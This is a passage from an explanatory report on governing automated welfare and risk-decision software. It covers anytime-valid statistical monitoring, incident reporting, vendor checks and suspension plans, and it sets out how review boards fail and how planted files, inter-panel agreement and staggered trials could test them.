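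The result is weaker evidence if the board has been checking all along and reacts to the first bad count. Suppose it examines 1,000 new cases each month and raises an alarm at 28 or more wrongful flags, which happens by chance about 5% of the time when the true rate is 2%. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Checking a running total has the same problem, because anyone who keeps repeating an ordinary significance test will eventually get an alarm even if nothing is wrong, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*.

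Checking less often would reduce false alarms but leave people without their payments for longer. Recent statistical methods let the board check as often as it likes. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes them as a bet against the claim being tested, which here is that the system is within its limit. If the claim is true, the bettor can't make money on average, so large winnings are evidence against it.

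In the simplest version that Zhou and colleagues describe, the board starts with a score of 1 and chooses an error rate that it wants to catch, say 3%. It multiplies the score by 0.03/0.02, or 1.5, for each wrongful flag, and by 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99, for every other case. If the true rate is 2% or lower, the chance that the score will ever reach 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often the board looks. After 32 wrongful flags in 1,000 cases, the score is

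1.5³² × (0.97/0.98)⁹⁶⁸ ≈ 21.

That is just enough for an alarm. With 31 wrongful flags, the score would be about 14.

The board has to choose the 3% before it sees any data. If it had chosen 4%, the same cases would give a score of about 9, so anyone choosing afterwards could produce or avoid an alarm. The method is also fairly slow, taking roughly 1,400 cases on average to reach a score of 20 if the true rate is 3%. The board could therefore set a lower boundary for a milder step, such as demanding an explanation at a score of 5. A compliant system has at most a 1 in 5 chance of ever reaching that score.

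An alarm is more useful if it identifies the kind of problem. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, followed two models that predict which American homeowners will pay off their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, more people refinance, so a model can get the total wrong while still ranking borrowers well. Xu monitored the total and the ranking information separately. In data from 2016 to 2025, the alarm for the total first went off in January 2018 for both models, while the main test for a weaker link between scores and repayment stayed below its threshold. A separate test for changes in that link signaled a decline in April 2018 in the model that nobody had retrained. A bank could fix an incorrect total by adjusting the overall level of the predictions, but a weaker link would call for a review of the model itself.

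Averages can also hide a failure that affects one group. In one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, an AI system that extracted information from clinical notes agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) offers a version that continuously tests for unfairness and can handle changes in the model or the population. These methods are still new in practice. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) presents them as the right foundation for monitoring risk decisions, but its own evaluation uses simpler thresholds.

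### Late answers, incidents and complaints

Statistical methods can't help if the agency miscounts its errors. An investigation may take three months, and if the agency counts open cases as correct flags, working slowly will make its error rate look low. It should report open cases separately. Someone outside the agency should also recheck a random sample of closed cases, because the agency has an interest in what counts as "wrongful".

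The agency should report serious events to the board within days instead of waiting to include them in a total. If a claimant loses a home after a wrongful flag, for example, the board should look at that case individually. Data monitoring committees similarly work from summary tables most of the time, but may look closely at deaths and other events that the treatment probably caused. The agency should also report near misses, such as a batch of 400 wrong letters that a clerk stopped before they went out.

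Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, but their number is a poor guide to the amount of harm. The number may fall because the system improved or because people gave up on the helpline. Each quarter, the board's staff could telephone 30 randomly chosen claimants whom the score had flagged, whether or not they had complained, and ask what happened to them.

### When the developer holds the information

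The welfare agency can do the most important part of the monitoring, counting wrongful flags, without the vendor's help, because it knows which claims the score flagged, how the investigations ended and who complained. But it can't see whether the vendor has changed the model or whether another city has found the same fault.

The contract should therefore require the vendor to keep the approved version running, give notice before changing it, and report serious faults at other customers. The agency can partly check compliance by running the same 200 made-up claims through the system every week. If the answers change more than they normally do, something in the system has probably changed. The agency should keep these claims secret and replace some regularly, because a vendor that knows them could build a system that handles them perfectly but fails on real ones.

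An outside auditor can also learn a lot just by sending cases to the system. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) describes tests in which the auditor reveals one case at a time and stops once there is enough evidence. The tests can work with different levels of access, but when the auditor uses more detailed outputs than the yes-or-no decisions, they only approximately test whether those decisions are fair.

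Monitoring is harder for small deployers. An office with 100 cases a month would need 14 months to collect the 1,400 in the example. A regulator could spot a shared fault much sooner by combining results from many offices that use the same version for the same purpose. Such pooling is unlikely to happen by itself, since Rao and colleagues list poor sharing of information about data, model components and incidents among the main obstacles to monitoring.

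### Switching a system off

A board may hesitate to suspend a system that a service can no longer run without. Canada's directive on automated decisions, as quoted in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (2023), addresses part of this problem by calling for scheduled monitoring of outcomes, and for contingency plans or backup systems in case the automated system is unavailable. But a backup that works for a one-day outage may not last through a six-month suspension, especially if the caseworkers who knew the old process have left.

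The 5% of claims that caseworkers handle without the score also keep the old process in use. An agency with 1,000 claims a month would process 50 this way. It could also switch the score off for a day each year to find out what fails. The agency should include the cost of this when it first compares the software with the alternatives.

The board should be able to suspend a system for one function, office or group of claimants without shutting it down entirely. If the fraud score is wrongly stopping payments, the agency can restart the payments immediately and continue its investigations. Software that calculates everyone's benefit is harder to suspend, because turning it off could leave every claimant without money. The agency could keep paying the last correct amount while it returns to an earlier version, if the contract requires the vendor to keep one available.

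When an immediate shutdown would hurt more people than the fault does, the board could allow a wind-down with a fixed end date, weekly error counts and a person checking every harmful decision. Managers will often say they can't run the service without the system, so the exit plan in the agency's original submission should state how many staff a shutdown would require and how long the backlog would last.

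Switching off the system doesn't help people it has already flagged. The agency has to find and recheck the decisions about them, which it can do only if it recorded which version of the system produced each one.

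## How a board fails, and how to tell

A welfare agency with good records can work out which of its decisions were wrong. It is harder to tell whether the board that approved the agency's software is doing its job, because a failing board may still meet on time, take minutes and publish approvals. A board could fail in at least eight ways. Research from related fields supports some of them, while others are conjecture.

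| Failure | What an outsider might see | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Conditions get milder for similar uses, and members leave for jobs with deployers | Random assignment of cases, pay from a common fund, and rechecks by outsiders |
| Choosing a lenient board | Deployers move to another board after a refusal | A shared register of refusals and withdrawals |
| Ethics washing | Publicity mentions the board, but nobody can find its decisions | A rule that anyone who cites a review must publish the whole decision |
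| Box-ticking | The same sentences appear in file after file | Shorter forms, and reasons specific to each case |
| Splitting or relabelling projects | Several small projects share a vendor, a manager or data | Counting linked projects as one use, and checking purchase records |
| Spread into trivial cases | The caseload and the waiting time grow, but the board changes little | Dropping triggers that rarely lead to a change |
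| Excessive caution | The board keeps asking for more evidence | An estimate of what each month of delay costs, and to whom |
| Managers feeling relieved of responsibility | Managers answer criticism by pointing to the approval | A named manager who stays answerable for the system |

### Capture and lenient boards

A board can be captured without bribery, because its members depend on deployers for information, meet the same managers every month, and may gradually adopt the managers' view of what is reasonable. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulators are more prone to capture where technology changes fast, companies know more than the regulator, and resources are concentrated. All three conditions apply to AI, and a part-time board would probably resist capture less well than a regulator.

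The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants. Half the plants, chosen at random, moved to a new system that assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. Each reading had a 20% chance of an unannounced recheck by independent engineers. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

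Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The new system cut these false passes by 80%, and the plants then polluted less. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests the incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters.

Gujarat already had safeguards on paper. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off dishonest auditors. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) compares audit systems partly by whether they rotate auditors in this way, but rotation did little good in Gujarat while the plants still chose and paid their auditors. The low price was also a warning sign. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, which for most of them was less than an honest audit would have cost to carry out. A review board's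 fee should raise the same suspicion if it is too low to cover reading the file.

Unlike a pollution reading, a board's judgement often has no right answer. The changes in Gujarat were also introduced together, so the experiment can't show which of them worked. It still strongly supports the common fund and random assignment that Kalkar and colleagues propose.

Competition between reviewers can make them more lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* analyses 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed more vehicles, and they were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Review boards that compete for deployers' fees would face the same temptation to be lenient.

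### Ethics washing and box-ticking

Schultz, Conti and Seele (2024), in *Digital ethicswashing*, describe ethics washing as misleading communication that makes AI look ethical without substance behind it. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) adds a motive, which is to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would force real concessions. Motives are hard to prove, so an outsider should look at what the board changed.

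Counting a company's words is a poor way to judge whether it acts responsibly. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, found the word "ethics" or a close relative in only 16 of 424 articles on OpenAI's website. In 2024 alone, "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times. The company clearly prefers the vocabulary of safety to that of ethics.

The mere existence of a board may reassure people too much. Kaiser, Major and colleagues, in *Presumed Fair*, ran six experiments on diversity programmes. In one, 245 white American adults read about an investment company with either a diversity statement or an ordinary mission statement, and some also learned that it had promoted 28% of its white staff but only 10% of its minority staff. Across the experiments, white people and men thought companies with diversity programmes treated disadvantaged groups more fairly, even when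 the evidence showed otherwise, and reacted more harshly to employees who accused those companies of discrimination.

Kaiser and colleagues cite a study that found a similar pattern in over 1,000 federal civil rights decisions. Judges increasingly treated having such programmes as evidence of compliance, without asking whether they worked. Nobody seems to have run the same experiments with AI review boards. If the effect also occurs with these boards, a claimant whose payment stopped by mistake could find it harder to get a hearing because a board had approved the software. That is another reason not to let an approval defeat a legal claim.

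Box-ticking can happen without anyone intending to deceive. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. More than 120 reported that work on ethics, fairness and safety got lower priority than other AI development. Staff in several studies feared that a lack of time and money was turning their work into a "check-the-box" exercise. In one study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they picked to justify the model. A board could easily mistake a long file of such results for careful work.

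Deng and colleagues also report progress, including more routine fairness testing and more specialised jobs. Most of the studies relied on interviews, which are good at revealing pressures but can't show how often a review lacks substance.

A board can fail because projects reach it too late. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them ethics workers in technology companies. Product managers controlled the time and money, and their launch dates came first. Teams often asked for ethics advice only after they had trained the model, when changing course was expensive. An outsider could measure this by counting the days between each submission and the planned launch. If most files arrive two weeks before launch, the board has little chance of changing anything important.

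### Uses that never reach the board

A deployer can avoid a review trigger by splitting a project. If the trigger is 10,000 people a year, an agency with 24,000 claimants could run three "pilots" of 8,000 each. It is unclear how often deployers would do this, but they have an obvious incentive.

There is better evidence that people fail to refer projects because they sincerely think review is for someone else. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) began as an attempt to improve one technology organisation's templates, checklists and audits for responsible AI (RAI). After sitting in on governance and project meetings and interviewing five staff members, the researchers concluded that the more pressing problem was resistance and disconnection among the people meant to use these tools.

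One director told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed his company's fairness team, because each product team had its own standards and ethical problems "rarely surface". Yet academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms. These are small studies, but they show why a board can't tell from its own caseload whether it is receiving the projects that need review, since that caseload would never include products like this director's.

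### Too many cases and too much caution

A board's scope can grow after every scandal, because adding a trigger for review looks more responsible than removing one. This can lead to a backlog like San Diego's. The board should record which trigger brought in each case. If a trigger produces 60 cases in two years and the board changes only one of them, it should probably drop that trigger, unless the one case was very serious.

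A board may also become too cautious, because people blame it for harm but not for lost benefits. In an invented example, software could find 500 households that are each missing £40 a week in welfare payments. If the board delayed the software by 26 weeks, the households would lose £520,000 in total, and none of them would know whom to blame.

It is unknown how strongly this would affect AI boards. Tracking refused systems that other organisations use anyway would be more informative than counting refusals, which can't settle the question because a refusal may be right. If most of those systems work well under similar conditions, the board is probably too strict.

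### Managers who feel relieved of responsibility

A manager may check less carefully because the board will check later. Schuett and colleagues raise this possibility for teams that assess risk, but offer no data on it. Ali and colleagues found something similar even without a powerful board. Some product teams treated ethics as "somebody else's problem" and tried to hand all the work to the ethics staff, although only the product team understood the model. Sahoo and colleagues argue that ethics paperwork can replace action, but their argument rests on an assumption in their model, not on data.

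Moral licensing is a different mechanism, in which people feel freer to behave badly after doing something good. A manager might feel entitled to cut a corner after submitting to a demanding review. *A meta analytic review of moral licensing dataset* summarises 91 studies with 7,397 participants, which together showed a fairly small effect of 0.31 standard deviations. Effects tended to be larger in published studies than in unpublished ones, which suggests that the true effect is smaller.

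Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, later combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and corrected for this bias. They found a moderate effect of about half a standard deviation when other people were watching, and none when nobody was. People may therefore use a good deed mainly as a credential in front of an audience. A manager who cites the board's approval when challenged would fit this pattern.

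It is much less clear whether an organisation's good deeds affect its staff in this way. *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* reports a field experiment with more than 1,500 workers, in which 24% more of them shirked their main duties when the employer promoted its social responsibility. Burbano and Chiles found the opposite in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct* (2018). They hired people to make market research calls and secretly owned the phone numbers, so they could compare what workers reported with what happened. Workers who heard about the employer's good works misreported 0.65 fewer calls out of five. Burbano and Chiles point out that an earlier version of the first experiment found a significant effect only when the employer said it was donating on the workers' behalf.

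None of these experiments involved a review board, so licensing after an approval is conjecture. It seems more likely that product teams simply rely on the board. An outsider could check for this by comparing how much testing the teams did before and after the board began work.

### What a board's figures can show

A board should publish some basic measures each year, and outsiders should know how each can mislead.

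| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases changed | Whether review affects systems | Edits to a letter count the same as a new appeal route |
| Share refused | Whether the board is willing to say no | Deployers may withdraw bad projects first |
| Share of refusals overridden | Whether the board has real power | A board that never objects has nothing to override |
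| Conditions met on time | Whether deployers do what they agreed | Vague conditions are easy to meet |
| Time to decision | How much delay the board causes | A very fast board may not be reading the files |
| Serious incidents in uses never referred | Whether dangerous uses escape review | People report more incidents where someone is watching |

A board needs to check that its conditions are met. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that the client did not carry out. That figure is the share of auditors who reported this, not the share of recommendations that clients ignored.

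Incidents need to be sorted before they are useful for judging a board. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a regulator records 30 serious incidents in a year, 24 of them in uses the board never saw. That share isn't alarming by itself, since most uses never go to a board. But if nine of the 24 met a written trigger for review, someone failed to refer them. The other 15 may show that the triggers are too narrow.

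### Planted files

A regulator could test a board by slipping invented submissions into its caseload, as GAO did with its fake medical device. One might report error rates from a different city. Another might promise an appeal route that can't restore a payment for six months. Some should describe sound systems, because otherwise a board that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Members should know that some files are planted but not which ones, just as the auditors in Gujarat knew about the rechecks but not when they would happen. The test also needs more than a few files, because a board that catches the flaw in all five planted files could still have a true detection rate as low as 55% (0.55⁵ is about 5%). Catching ten out of ten would raise that lower limit to about 74%. A busy board can't hear many invented cases, so collecting ten may take two or three years.

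### Two panels and the same files

Another test is to give the same files to two panels that don't talk to each other. In this invented example, they judge 40 files:

| | Panel B approves | Panel B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Panel A approves** | 25 | 5 |
| **Panel A refuses** | 5 | 5 |

The panels agree on 30 of the 40 files, or 75%. Because each panel approves three-quarters of its files, they would often agree by chance. If each chose its approvals at random, on average both would approve 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of files and both would refuse 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%, so they would agree on 62.5%, or 25 files.

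Cohen's kappa is a standard measure that allows for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

κ = (0.75 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.33.

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These panels were a third of the way from chance to complete agreement. Panel B would have approved five of the ten files that Panel A refused, so a deployer's outcome depends heavily on which panel gets the case.

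Forty files give only a rough estimate. The 95% range for this kappa runs from about 0 to 0.7, and 160 files would narrow it to between about 0.15 and 0.5. Kappa also depends on the mix of decisions. If the panels both approved 15 files, both refused 15 and split on the other ten, they would still agree on 75%, but kappa would be 0.5. Comparisons between boards should therefore use the same files.

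Reading the ten disputed files is probably more useful than knowing the number. If the panels disagreed about the facts, the submission form may be missing a question. If they agreed on the facts but not on how much harm is acceptable, the full board needs to set a precedent.

Agreement doesn't prove that the panels are right. Two captured panels might approve all 40 files and agree perfectly. Kappa would then be undefined, because chance would also predict complete agreement.

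The example also shows how little an approval rate reveals. Both panels approve 75% of files, but they often disagree about which ones. A 95% approval rate could mean that deployers know the standards and fix or drop their worst projects before submitting them, or that members sign whatever arrives. Stanford's panel eventually supported every proposal in its first year, yet some research teams changed their designs because of its review. To tell good boards from captured ones, an outsider would have to compare early drafts with the approved versions and see how the board handles planted files.

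### A study of whether boards reduce harm

A board could pass all these tests without making anyone safer. Testing whether a board improves safety would require comparing organisations that have one with similar organisations that don't. Experiments are rare in this field. Only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed were controlled experiments.

Staggered introduction would be a practical design. Suppose a government wants boards to review the benefits software of 24 agencies. No agency has a board for the first six months, and then another six agencies, chosen at random, get one every six months until all 24 have one. At each stage, researchers compare the agencies that have a board with those still waiting, and each agency with its own past. Politicians may find this easier to accept than a design that leaves half the agencies without a board.

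The study's main outcome should be all wrongful decisions, including those that staff make without software. Otherwise a board could appear to succeed just by blocking software while caseworkers went on making the same mistakes by hand. Independent caseworkers should recheck a random sample of decisions at every agency, without knowing which agencies have a board. The researchers should also count late payments and benefits that people never received, to measure the harm caused by caution.

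Having only 24 agencies is a serious limit. Rechecking 500 decisions at each would give 12,000, but decisions within an agency resemble each other because the same staff, rules and software produce them. With a modest correlation of 0.02 within agencies, a simple comparison of agencies would be only as informative as one using about 1,100 independent decisions. Comparing each agency with its own past helps, and adding agencies helps far more than rechecking more decisions at each one.

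Shared vendors could also make a board seem to have had no effect. If a board makes a vendor fix its software, the agencies still waiting for a board may get the same fix. Researchers could reduce this problem by introducing boards at the same time in all agencies that share a vendor, but they would then have fewer groups to compare. Agencies may also improve their systems before their boards start, which would hide some of the benefit.

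The study would test several measures together, as the Gujarat experiment did. If wrongful decisions fell, the cause might be the board's veto, its published reasons or just the extra testing that agencies did before submitting. Researchers could partly separate the effect of testing from the rest by requiring a randomly chosen half of the agencies to start testing six months before their board begins. They would still learn little about rare disasters, because the 24 agencies might not have any in the study's two or three years.
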